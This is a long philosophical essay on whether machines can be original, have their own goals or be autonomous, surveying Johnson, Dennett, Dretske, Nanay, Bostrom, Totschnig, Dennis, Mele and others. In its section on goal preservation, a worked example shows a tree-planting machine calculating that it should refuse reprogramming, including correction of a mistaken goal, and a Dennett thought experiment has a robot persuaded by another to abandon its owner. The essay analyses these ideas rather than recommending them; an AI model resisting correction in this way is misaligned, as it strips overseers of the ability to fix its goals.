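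If even a few of these proofs hold up, models can do more than retrieve what people have written. The training data explain how a model knew Balaban's techniques, but not how it produced a proof that Balaban never completed. The model was probably recombining existing mathematics, as Farrell and colleagues could reply, but most mathematicians do the same, and we credit them with the new theorems they prove that way.

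### Can an output be original because nobody can explain it?

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought that surprising people was too easy, and in 2001 they proposed a harder standard, the *Lovelace Test*. A system passes if:

1. it produces some output;
2. the output isn't a fluke, such as a hardware error, but comes from a process the system can repeat;
3. its designers, or someone with their knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

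One view is that if designers can explain how their machine wrote a story, the creativity was theirs. Ferrucci and Bringsjord built a program called Brutus that wrote short stories about betrayal. Because they knew exactly how it did this, Brutus fails this test of creativity.

The test works less well for trained systems because "explain" can mean two things. The designers of a language model can always explain an output in general terms, by saying that training adjusted the weights and the weights produced the words. If this is enough, no trained system passes, but a poet would fail too, since we can say that her neurons produced the poem. If the designers have to trace how the weights led to these particular words, they usually can't. But then a model passes even when it recites "Mary Had a Little Lamb", which isn't original, because they can't fully trace that either.

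Turing pointed out that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do things we can't make sense of at all. A result can be baffling because it is brilliant or because it is noise. A colleague of the mathematician who wrote the Information Age article tried to read one of OpenAI's October papers and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. His bafflement isn't evidence that the paper is original. To find out whether it is, mathematicians would have to check whether the proof is valid and whether anyone had thought of it before.

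The test also makes originality depend on what the designers know. Suppose a model produces a new proof on Monday, and by Friday its designers have worked out in detail how its weights led to each step. The model would pass the test on Monday and fail it on Friday, although neither the model nor the proof had changed. If neuroscientists explained exactly how Mozart wrote his last symphony, we would still credit Mozart with it.

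### People learn from other people too

Turing's question about the planted seed challenges the view that an ability learned from others must belong to those who taught it, since hardly anyone invents their own language, arithmetic or recipe for bread. Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, calls thinking partly "a socially given capacity", although she doubts that machines share in it because they have no social lives. The Vatican also says that we learn with and through others.

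Farrell and colleagues agree that people depend on culture, but say that people also observe a changing world, build new models of it, revise these as evidence comes in, and think of new goals. If nobody did this, there would be nothing worth copying. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same, but in 2025 they thought all existing AI systems were very far from it.

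This seems a better place to draw the line, since it depends on what a learner adds rather than on whether it learned from others. The answer can then differ from one kind of work to another. In Go and in parts of mathematics, some systems have added something, helped by rules for checking whether they have succeeded. A model that writes a cover letter may add almost nothing to what earlier applicants wrote. In most of life, the evidence hasn't already been recorded, so someone has to go and collect it.

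There is also more to mathematics than finding proofs. The five physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result said of its written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, and mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as that it is. If a student handed in valid proofs that nobody could follow, her supervisor would be right to ask for more. But teaching her the subject and suggesting the problem wouldn't make the proofs his.

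## Do a machine's goals always belong to its makers?

A student can prove a theorem that her supervisor never could, even though he chose the problem. A machine's abilities might likewise be its own while its goals remain its makers'. The philosopher Deborah Johnson defended a similar view in *Computer systems* (2006), arguing that computers are part of the moral world but can never be moral agents by themselves, because they always act together with the people who design and use them.

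### The missing intention

Johnson starts from what she takes to be the standard account of action. On this account, five conditions have to hold before anyone can judge a piece of behaviour morally:

1. The agent has an internal state consisting of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an *intending to act*.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
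4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A hospital computer can meet the last four conditions. A change inside it causes it to send a signal, the signal turns off a patient's life support, and the patient dies. Johnson denies that it meets the first condition because she thinks computers have no mental states. She adds that even if we called some of their states mental, none would be an intention to act.

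Johnson explains this missing ingredient with a story. John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots her, but Jack doesn't. Since their beliefs and desires are identical, Johnson concludes that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and that the difference comes from their freedom. She admits that this freedom makes human action somewhat mysterious, but thinks nobody could be accountable without it.

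Some people reply that computers, especially neural networks, can be unpredictable too. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents, because the two might be alike.

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, objects that Johnson relies on a disputed theory of free will. According to this theory, called libertarianism (unrelated to the political view), a choice is free only if earlier events and the laws of nature didn't settle it. Others think people are free as long as they act on their own aims and nobody coerces or manipulates them. If they are right, a machine could in principle be free in the same way as John. If Johnson is right about what freedom requires but earlier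 events settle everything people do, then John is no freer than the hospital computer.

The first condition is about choosing, while the intent claim is about whose goals a machine has. A crow that hides food may lack Johnson's kind of freedom, but its goal doesn't belong to anyone else. Johnson needs the other half of her argument, about design, to show that a machine's goals belong to humans.

### Speed bumps, landmines and worms

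Johnson denies that computers intend anything, but she says they have intentionality, which she explains in terms of function. Designers leave an artefact *poised* to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. The designers of a search engine built it to turn words into lists of pages without writing down an answer to every query, and it remains poised to do this after they stop working on it. Someone who types in a query then uses it for her own purpose. Johnson therefore says that whatever a computer does involves a triad: the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user.

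In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) describes how Johnson and her colleague Thomas Powers apply this idea to a speed bump. A speed bump and a pothole both make drivers slow down, but only the speed bump is there for that purpose. Johnson and Powers conclude that only the speed bump is directed at cars, and that its directedness came from a designer.

Johnson's own examples are harder cases, because the people involved are far away or don't know what is happening. In one, soldiers bury a landmine during a battle, and many years later a child playing in the field steps on it and dies. Nobody was controlling the mine, and anything heavy enough would have set it off. Johnson still thinks it is a mistake to call its behaviour autonomous. Someone designed it to explode under pressure, and soldiers chose where to put it, so its behaviour resulted from the whole triad.

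In Johnson's other example, a program searches the internet for vulnerable computers and injects a worm into each one it finds. It learns from its attempts which method works best on which kind of machine, so eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson says this changes nothing, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." In her view, the designer and the user are taking a risk with something they don't fully understand.

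Johnson says outright that neither the soldiers nor the designers intended to kill that child, though their intentions explain why there was a mine in the field and why it exploded. So she can't be claiming that whatever a machine does carries out somebody's intention.

The learning program is also a weak test, because it learns only new ways to pursue a goal that people gave it. The bath-mat robot described earlier is a better one. It tends to drive towards white squares, and it learned to do so exactly as its makers programmed it to learn. But this tendency seems more like the pothole than the speed bump. A road crew may deliberately lay asphalt too thinly and cause a pothole, but the pothole isn't there to slow anyone down. Similarly, the robot's makers deliberately chose its reward and training rooms, which led to its attraction to white squares, but nobody gave it that attraction for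 a purpose.

Johnson writes that the intentional acts of designers put intentionality into artefacts. This is true of the bath-mat robot in the sense that its tendencies result from things people did on purpose, but not in the sense that people had those tendencies in mind.

### Three separate claims

Johnson's position combines three claims, and it is possible to accept some of them without the others:

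- *Machines have human causes.* However independently future computers behave, they will be direct or indirect products of human decisions and institutions.
- *What machines are directed at comes from people.* A machine's states are about something, and its behaviour is for something, only because people designed or used it that way.
- *People remain answerable for what machines do.*

A machine is a product of human behaviour and institutions, but this does little to show that its goals belong to its makers. Every adult is also such a product, and hardly anyone thinks a woman's goals therefore belong to her parents and teachers. One could reply that her parents didn't design her. That may matter, but then the argument depends on how design affects a thing's goals, not merely on the thing having human causes.

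The claim about answerability is moral and doesn't depend on where a machine's directedness comes from. A man who leaves a gate open may owe his neighbour for the crops that the cows eat, whether or not he meant them to eat the crops.

That leaves the claim about directedness, which the intent claim needs and which philosophers have disputed most.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Nanay (2006) observes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* that the usual way to challenge this claim is to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived. Dennett instead accepts that it is derived and argues that ours is too.

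He begins with the soft-drink machine that went to Panama. When someone drops in a quarter, or a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight, the machine goes into the same physical state and accepts it. The laws of physics explain both events equally well, so they can't be what makes accepting the disc a mistake. It is a mistake only because the machine's builders and owners want it to accept quarters, so the move to Panama could change what counted as a mistake.

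Searle and two other philosophers of mind, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, agreed with this account of vending machines but not with its extension to people. Suppose someone secretly takes a man called Jones to a distant planet, where animals of a different species look just like horses. Jones sees one and thinks it is a horse. The three philosophers hold that there is a fact about whether his thought is a mistake about horses or a correct thought about the local animals, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there is none about what the vending machine "really" means.

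Dennett challenges his opponents by asking us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has herself put into hibernation until 2401. Her capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and she can't count on her descendants to provide them. She could build a fixed shelter, but somebody might later build a motorway through it. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around, find fuel and keep out of danger.

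She will be unconscious and unable to steer the robot, so it must be able to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, the robot will meet rivals for fuel and water and will have to decide when to cooperate with them. It will work out subsidiary goals from its circumstances, and some might keep it busy for a century. Dennett adds that some of its projects may be unwise despite her best efforts. Another robot might even persuade it to put a different mission above protecting her, and it might destroy itself as a result.

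If every machine's intentionality is derived, this robot doesn't plan or decide anything, however well it behaves, since it is only an elaborate tool for keeping its owner alive. But Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes us in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve our genes, which can't look after themselves. We can pursue goals other than preserving our genes, but only by using the intelligence that natural selection gave us. So Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is merely derived, ours is derived too, from natural selection.

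Although the argument doesn't show that the robot thinks, it does show that anyone who denies this on the grounds that the robot has a designer needs to explain why our own history is different. An obvious answer is that natural selection isn't a mind, so we can't have borrowed our aboutness from it. Dennett grants that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks we can still ask what it selected an organ for, and that the organ's purpose is nothing more than that.

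But this answer gives the intent claim only limited support. If a sleeper's robot abandons her to serve another robot, her mind is still part of its history, and she explains why it exists and why anyone could persuade it. Her purpose, however, was to reach 2401, and the robot no longer pursues that. If it joined the other robot only because it expected an alliance to keep her safe, its final goal would still be hers. If it has abandoned her altogether, it is hard to see how its goal belongs to her. Whether something that people designed could decide to change its own final goal is a further question, but a machine can lose its maker's goal without making such a decision.

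### Can a machine acquire meanings by learning?

Searle and Dretske resisted Dennett's conclusion for different reasons. Searle held that we know from our own experience that our thoughts are about things, whatever their history, while a computer's states mean something only to the people who interpret them. Dretske granted that he might have less skill and knowledge than other people and still have everything essential to a rational agent. But he thought that even the most sophisticated computers of the 1980s lacked something essential, because their symbols had no meaning *for them* that affected what they did.

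When Dennett told him about the sleeper's robot, however, Dretske conceded that people could in principle build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment of its creation. At first, the robot's states have only the functions its engineers assigned. After the robot has spent some time responding to its surroundings and learning from the results, some of its states may have functions that nobody assigned.

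Suppose the robot repeatedly gets into trouble near rivers in spring, and an internal signal gradually comes to make it climb whenever the snow melts. On Dretske's view, the signal could now really be about floods, even though the engineers never thought about them, because of the role it has acquired in the robot's own behaviour. Dretske would then agree with Searle about vending machines but not about every possible machine. His view also damages the intent claim more than Dennett's argument does, because it gives a machine aboutness that does not come from its makers.

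Dennett thinks Dretske's account fails, partly because of an objection from Fodor. A learner can make mistakes only once it has finished learning what its signal means, and any date we choose for that seems arbitrary. If the robot climbs a hill one spring because of a burst water main, it may have made a mistake about floods, or it may still be learning that the signal covers burst pipes too. Dennett adds that if learning during one lifetime can give a state its meaning, then selection over many generations should be able to give meaning to states that animals are born with. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything, and its behaviour still has a purpose.

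The objection shows that meaning has no clear starting point. It doesn't follow that nothing ever acquires meaning, since children also learn words gradually, and there is no exact day on which a child starts to mean dogs and only dogs by "dog".

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Dennett had exaggerated the ambiguity. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compares interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram, in which each letter stands for another. A very short cryptogram can have two sensible solutions, and McCarthy had found a couple of examples. But when the message is much longer than its key, a second sensible solution is so unlikely that we can ignore the possibility. He thought the vending machine was misleading in the same way as a short cryptogram, because a quarter and a quarter-balboa have the same effect on it and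 its behaviour therefore fits two interpretations equally well. He thought a reasonably elaborate robot would do so many things that only one interpretation would fit them all.

McCarthy doesn't say that the one sensible interpretation of a robot's goals must be its makers'. Codebreakers can read a message without asking the sender, by finding the solution that fits it. If we can work out a robot's goals from its behaviour in the same way, the interpretation that fits might horrify its makers.

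### Did natural selection design us?

Nanay argues that Dennett's comparison between engineers and natural selection rests on a misunderstanding of how selection works. He raises two objections.

Dennett's argument depends on natural selection explaining why we have the traits we have. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argued that it can't, because selection only eliminates things. Suppose an animal has two young, a female with a useful new mutation and a male without it. The male dies early, while the female survives and has a daughter with the same mutation. The daughter has it because it appeared in her mother and she inherited it, so her uncle's death seems to have nothing to do with it.

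Other philosophers, including Karen Neander, reply that selection can help explain traits when it works cumulatively, with later changes building on earlier ones. This seems plausible for a trait like the eye. If selection hadn't repeatedly spread slightly better eyes through the population, there would have been far fewer animals in which the next improvement could occur. Nanay has defended a version of this reply elsewhere, so here he argues only that Dennett is relying on a controversial claim.

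The other objection is more original. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why this corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. Hearts are more complicated, because nobody selected *my* heart. Selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping blood, and mine has that function only if it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay asks what makes it the same type, and finds problems with every answer:

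| What might make two organs the same type | Nanay's problem with it |
|---|---|
| They have the same function | Function is what we were trying to explain, so this is circular |
| They have the same shape and structure | A malformed heart is still a heart, and hearts vary a lot between species |
| Copies of the same genes produced them | An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg would then be the same type |

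Counting only genes copied from *recent* ancestors would rule out the wing and the foreleg, but "recent" would have to reach back much further for eyes than for forelimbs, because an eagle's eye does seem to be the same type of organ as the ancient amphibian's eye. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same job while it came to favour forelimbs for a new one. So we are again using functions to sort the organs. He concludes that a programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's intentionality, and that natural selection isn't enough to explain ours.

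Explaining function by evolutionary history may be less circular than Nanay suggests. We could trace the line of organs that led to my heart and ask what the last few thousand generations of them did that helped their owners reproduce. We wouldn't need to know in advance what my heart is for, or what to call it. The choice of a few thousand generations is somewhat arbitrary, but it would only make some functions a little vague, which Dennett already accepts.

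The intent claim depends more on whether Nanay is right about computers. A programmer's design may well explain the states of a program written line by line, but nobody designed the bath-mat robot's inner states, so design doesn't explain what they are about. Their content, if they have any, depends on the white charging mat and on what happened to earn points during training. If, as Nanay says, intentionality is derived only if a designer's work is enough to explain it, some trained systems may not have derived intentionality. He himself writes that denying that computers have only derived intentionality "seems more and more promising", because successful systems acquire impressive capacities without built-in routines. He also stresses that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think.

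### What each side has to accept

Dennett accepts a difficult consequence of his view. If a thought means what it means only because of its role in a larger scheme, the person thinking it has no special authority about its meaning, and sometimes there is no fact about what it means. Saul Kripke, a philosopher of language, sympathized with the natural response that this is bizarre. Surely I know directly that by "plus" I mean addition, and not some other operation that gives the same answers for all the sums I've ever done.

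People who hold that human thoughts have original intentionality can keep that view, but they have to explain what gives it to us and why a machine must lack it. They can't just point to the machine's history, because we have one too. If they appeal to first-person experience, they need a reason to think that no machine could have it. If they appeal to learning, as Dretske did, they have to accept that machines that learn in the right way also have original intentionality.

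Johnson can avoid some of this dispute because her account of an artefact's intentionality needs only functions. But anyone who uses her account to defend the intent claim has to say whether a machine's goals are human because people caused them or because people intended them. The first version is true but hardly worth making, since it allows the goals to be ones that no human ever had. The landmine, the bath-mat robot and the sleeper's robot all count against the second.

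Even if Dennett's opponents are right about meaning, the strong version still fails, because a robot with no real goals isn't pursuing its makers' goals either.

### Who answers for the machine?

People who defend the intent claim often worry less about meaning than about people using a machine's supposed autonomy as an excuse. Johnson says treating computers as independent moral agents is dangerous because it disconnects what they do from the people who build and deploy them. It also encourages the belief that technology develops by itself, which makes people less likely to try to change its direction.

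The opposite worry is that blaming people may be unfair. We normally hold someone responsible for a harm only if she helped cause it, could have known it might happen and was free to act differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there is a growing *responsibility gap*: the less people can control or intervene in what a complex machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. His argument would make little sense if machines always carried out their makers' intentions, because people can be expected to foresee what they intend.

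A similar problem can arise with machines that don't learn. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to early reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others. So difficulty in assigning blame isn't evidence that a machine had its own goals.

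Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that we should hold some machines *accountable* without holding them responsible. Their proposal depends on *levels of abstraction*, which are ways of describing a system by choosing what to observe. An engineer can describe a trading program as electrical signals, as lines of code, or as something that reacts to prices, acts without prompting and changes its strategy. Floridi and Sanders hold that a system is a moral agent if, at an appropriate level, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive in this way, and its actions can do good or harm. It needs no free will or inner life. They compare such systems to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save someone's life, and we train or correct dogs that behave badly, but we don't think dogs are morally responsible. People can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly.

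This is sensible advice about what to do with a faulty program, and people can follow it without settling the debate about original intentionality. But deleting a trading program doesn't repay the people whose savings it lost. Floridi and Sanders have to accept that their kind of accountability leaves somebody else to make amends. The comparison with dogs suggests this might be the program's owner, since we often expect owners to pay for what their dogs do.

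Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, use the idea of levels to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They imagine a table that controls an agent by listing what it will do in each situation. If the agent can't change its table, a customer who sees only its behaviour may think it is making decisions, but a designer who can see the table knows it isn't. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that this agent isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

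Grodzinsky and colleagues then consider an agent that can rewrite its whole table. A delivery robot might start with the entry "if the lift is full, wait" and, after several long waits, replace it with "if the lift is full, take the stairs". They allow that such an agent could have machine versions of learning and intentionality, and could meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, but they say its designer would still have a strong moral responsibility. They therefore reject the idea that a machine can gain responsibility only if somebody else loses it.

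*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* attributes the responsibility gap to human choice. If people release machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will be because they decided to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without any practice of assigning responsibility. This seems right as long as someone can refuse. But a nurse who has to use whatever machine the hospital bought made none of these decisions, and the public tends to blame whoever was nearest to an accident, even if that person had little control.

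In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more precise tests of whether people are still in control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A system passes the *tracing* test if the outcome goes back to an earlier decision by someone who understood enough to answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he was able to decide whether to start drinking. A system passes the *tracking* test if its behaviour responds to the reasons people actually have for using it.

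A machine can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a farmer uses a camera to warn her about wolves, but its developers trained it on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns, so it learned to detect snow instead. When a wolf walks into the yard in July, the camera classifies it as a husky and gives no warning. The farmer can rightly complain to the developers, who chose the pictures and could have checked them, even though neither she nor they wanted a snow detector.

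## Can something that was designed set its own goals?

The farmer's camera learned to detect snow without deciding to. A fully autonomous machine would decide its own goals. People give two main reasons for thinking that nothing designed could do this. One is that a rational machine would never give up the goal it started with. The other is that any decision it made would only reflect desires its designers gave it.

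### Degrees of autonomy

The philosopher Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, treats a machine as autonomous to the extent that it controls itself. An agent can control itself without controlling everything that affects it. A footballer can't stop the wind, but a good one allows for it when taking a free kick. Designers affect a machine more deeply than the wind affects a footballer, because they also shape whatever does the controlling.

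Wheeler starts from Margaret Boden's account of three ways in which an agent can have more or less control over itself:

- Its own past experience may shape its behaviour, so that two agents built alike come to respond differently to the same thing.
- The mechanisms behind its behaviour may arise from within instead of following a designer's plan. In a simulation by Craig Reynolds, each virtual bird only avoids getting too close to its neighbours or too far from them, and roughly matches their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together as it passes obstacles, although no rule mentions a flock.
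- The agent may be able to reflect on these mechanisms and change them.

Each of these comes in degrees, so on Boden's account autonomy does too. Three machines from earlier in the discussion come out very differently:

| Machine | Effect of its own experience | Self-generated mechanisms | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | None | None, since an engineer planned the trigger | None |
| Go program that taught itself | Large, since its skill comes from games it played | Many, since nobody wrote its strategies | None, since it can't consider whether to stop trying to win |
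| Language-model agent | Large during training, but afterwards mostly limited to the text and notes it works from | Many, since nobody wrote the rules it follows | Some, since it can criticise its plans and rewrite its notes, but it usually can't change its weights |

The language-model agent is the hardest to place. Boden thought experience mattered partly because it makes each agent an individual, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same training and differing only in their instructions and conversation histories. An agent can also write a sensible criticism of its own plan, but the reasons it writes down may not be what produces its behaviour, so it is unclear how much this reflection counts.

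Wheeler thinks that Boden's account, though useful, leaves out a requirement for full autonomy, which is that the agent can form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. The Go program could learn from many more games without ever considering whether Go was worth playing. A language-model agent will write a life-plan if asked, but it won't necessarily follow it.

Wheeler admits that this requirement raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether planning a life takes consciousness. He suggests starting with the easier question of whether a machine could acquire new values and desires through experience. Some researchers think the human brain does this by Bayesian inference, a rule for adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in, which engineers already use in AI.

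Suppose a household robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to the claim that its owner likes quiet evenings. She then turns off the radio, which she is twice as likely to do if she likes quiet. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 2/3. The robot now has a better belief about what its owner values, but the calculation gives it no reason to value quiet. Evidence can show that a belief is false, but it is much less clear what would show that a desire is mistaken. So Bayesian inference probably gives a machine only part of what it needs to revise its own values.

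### Why a rational agent might keep its goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have both argued that a rational agent will not change its final goal. The agent judges every possible action, including changing that goal, by the goal it has now. If it stops pursuing the goal, it will probably achieve less of it.

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to plant trees, and an engineer offers to reprogram it to clean beaches. If the machine refuses, it has a 90% chance of planting 1,000 trees and will otherwise plant none. If it accepts, it will certainly clean fifty beaches, and there is a 10% chance that it will plant 50 trees along the way. The machine compares the expected number of trees:

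refuse: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 trees

accept: 0.1 × 50 = 5 trees

The machine therefore refuses. It decides before the change, using its present goal, so the fifty clean beaches have no value to it. This is true even though accepting would have been much better under the new goal.

The machine should sometimes let the engineer reprogram it. For example, a donor might promise to plant 2,000 trees if the machine accepts. If the machine thinks there is an 80% chance that he will keep his word, accepting is worth 0.8 × 2,000 + 5 = 1,605 trees, so it should accept. The argument therefore shows that a rational agent changes its final goal only when its present goal favours the change.

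By this argument, a machine would protect any goal it had, whether or not its makers intended it. That seems to help the intent claim when the machine has its makers' goal, because its resistance to change then serves them. But if a mistake in training had left it with the goal of digging holes, the same calculation would lead it to refuse when its makers tried to correct the mistake.

Totschnig considers the objection that people do change their final goals. A woman who has given years to a political cause may decide to devote herself to her family instead. Defenders of the argument reply that she never had one final goal, only a jumble of motives left by evolution and society, and that a different motive is now the strongest. They add that engineers could build a machine without this flaw. Totschnig grants that this account is probably right about some people. The reply also suggests a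 limit to the argument, because a machine whose training left it with a jumble of motives might change its goals as people do.

### Paper clips with no paper left

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. Today's machines don't seem to work this way. Engineers could program a self-driving car to knock down stop signs instead of taking people to work, without changing what it knows about roads. But the car can learn only about traffic, whereas a machine with general intelligence would keep learning, and what it learned could affect what it took its goal to be.

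He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it, another bent piece of wire may no longer be a paper clip. If the machine concludes that it would not be, it has a reason to stop well before that point.

Its makers could try to prevent this by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, so anyone who uses the term relies on physics. An eighteenth-century chemist might have built a machine to collect phlogiston, a substance that people then believed burning things released. If the machine learned that phlogiston doesn't exist, it could give up, or it could try to work out what the chemist would have wanted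 if he had known modern chemistry.

Reinterpreting a goal doesn't always change it. A doctor who learns about germs begins washing her hands, but she still wants to cure people. Defenders can therefore say that the paper-clip machine has only learned more about its goal. Bostrom recognizes that a machine might discover that its ways of thinking about values rested on confusions, and he says it is an open question how to keep its goal on course through such discoveries. Totschnig thinks the difference between learning more about a goal and changing it hardly matters in practice, since nobody can predict how a machine far more intelligent than we are would interpret our words. This is a serious problem for the intent claim, because a machine could keep the wording of its goal forever and still end up doing something its makers never had in mind.

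Totschnig also argues that a generally intelligent machine would ask whether its goal was valid. It would know that a goal gets its validity from some value or principle, and it would adopt only goals that fitted the values it recognized. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from each agent's own will. Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever view is right.

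This argument seems weaker than the one about meaning, though he considers it incontrovertible. A historian who doesn't care about honour can still understand exactly why medieval knights fought for it. A machine might likewise understand how people justify their goals without feeling any need to justify its own. And if values come from an agent's own will, the tree-planting machine might examine its will and find only a desire for trees.

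### Good enough, or by mistake

The computer scientist Louise Dennis thinks machines might change their goals for more ordinary reasons. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), she points out that real machines can't compare every possible action, so a machine with limited time may do better to take the first option that is good enough. Suppose the tree planter accepts any option that it expects to result in at least 500 trees, and the first one it considers is a change of goal that would still result in 600. It accepts the change, although keeping its original goal would have resulted in 900.

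Even a machine that always looks for the best option has to rely on a model of the world, and that model can't be perfect unless it is as complicated as the world itself. The machine might therefore do something that changes its goal without predicting the change.

These are good reasons to doubt that a machine's goal is safe from change, but not all of them are reasons to call the machine autonomous. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease have made some patients compulsive gamblers, and we wouldn't say those patients chose their new goals. Much the same is true of a machine that changes its goal by mistake.

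Dennis also questions whether a machine must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine that makes paper clips because its final goal is to serve humanity. When it judges that people have enough, it starts making something else. Totschnig would presumably say that it isn't fully autonomous, because its final goal stays the same. Dennis replies that the final goal could be so complex that the machine would take up and drop many projects, and most people would call it autonomous.

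Both descriptions of this machine seem fair. But if its makers chose the goal of serving humanity, its final goal is still theirs, however many projects it takes up. Similarly, if a robot makes alliances only to protect its sleeping owner, its final goal is still hers.

It's unclear how much of this applies to language models, which don't calculate an expected number of trees, or of anything else, before producing each word. We need experiments to find out whether they try to preserve their goals.

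### A goddess plans a life

Even if a machine examines its goals and replaces them, its designers could have built it so that it would make exactly that choice. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a man in a similar position, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out how to assemble a zygote (a fertilized egg) that, if placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about after thinking carefully about what to do. Diana does this and never interferes again. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks it over and does what Diana wanted.

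Mele's *zygote argument* goes:

1. Ernie doesn't act freely, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. In a world like this, nothing about the way an ordinary zygote comes to exist makes anyone freer than Ernie.
3. So nobody in such a world acts freely.

Mele doesn't say that the argument succeeds. People who think that engineers deprive a machine of autonomy by designing it will want to accept the first step, but then they have to deal with the second. If our own world works like Diana's, they have to either deny that anyone is free or find a difference between Ernie and the rest of us.

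Many *compatibilists*, who think that people could still be free in a world like Diana's, reject the first step. On one version of their view, from Harry Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she has considered the desires that move her and endorses them, wherever they came from. A drug addict who gives in to a craving he hates isn't acting freely, but Ernie is, because he endorses his desires. And if an identical zygote had formed by chance and led to an identical life for Ernie's neighbour, it would be strange to hold the neighbour responsible for what he did but excuse Ernie.

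If this is right, a machine could be autonomous even though people designed its desires. It would have to be able to reflect on those desires and endorse them, which the Go program cannot do.

An older story of Mele's suggests that origins can matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less hard but is doing well in her own way. Their dean is unhappy with this, so he hypnotises Beth until her psychology matches Ann's. Beth now endorses a life of hard work as completely as Ann does, but most of us would say the dean has damaged her autonomy.

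A compatibilist can reply that the dean overrode desires Beth already had. Ernie had no earlier desires for Diana to override, and a machine that comes into existence with its desires in place has none either. This reply works less well for a trained system, because an early stage of training may give it tendencies that a later stage removes. But a partly trained system probably has nothing like Beth's settled plans for her life.

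### Is design a kind of manipulation?

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that every designed machine is like a victim of hidden manipulation. If one man secretly restricts what another can do, so that he can harm only one of two people, the second man may still be responsible, because he may really want to harm the person he chooses. But if the first man plants the desire to cause harm, the second no longer chooses freely, even though he feels that he does. Courtenage thinks designers do this to machines by deciding in advance what a machine will believe and want so that it will achieve their goal.

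He doesn't think a machine could escape its designers' influence by rewriting its own code. It would have to use its original design to decide what to rewrite, so that influence would carry over into every new version. Adding randomness wouldn't help either, since the designers would have chosen to add it.

The argument about rewriting is too strong, because it would also imply that nobody can freely question the values they grew up with, since they do so with habits of thought they got partly from their parents. Courtenage could reply that parents influence their children without controlling them. That is plausible, but then a machine's autonomy depends on how much influence its designers have, which varies from one designer to another.

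He accepts something like this. If people built a robot with only the general aim of making humans happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how, he thinks its design might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible for its actions. He doesn't say how weak the design would have to be.

Trained systems make this hard to judge. Diana got exactly the action she wanted, whereas the makers of the bath-mat robot didn't get the clean floors they wanted. They never planned for the robot to want white squares, so they can't have manipulated it into wanting them the way the dean manipulated Beth. But the robot didn't choose this goal either, so their failure doesn't make it autonomous.

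### A servant who loves the work

In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) imagines machines that matter morally, are about as sophisticated as people, and want nothing except to serve us. They enjoy serving, nobody asks them to do anything immoral, and they could leave at any time, though they never will. Bales argues that creating them this way would still impair their autonomy, and that this gives us a strong reason not to do it.

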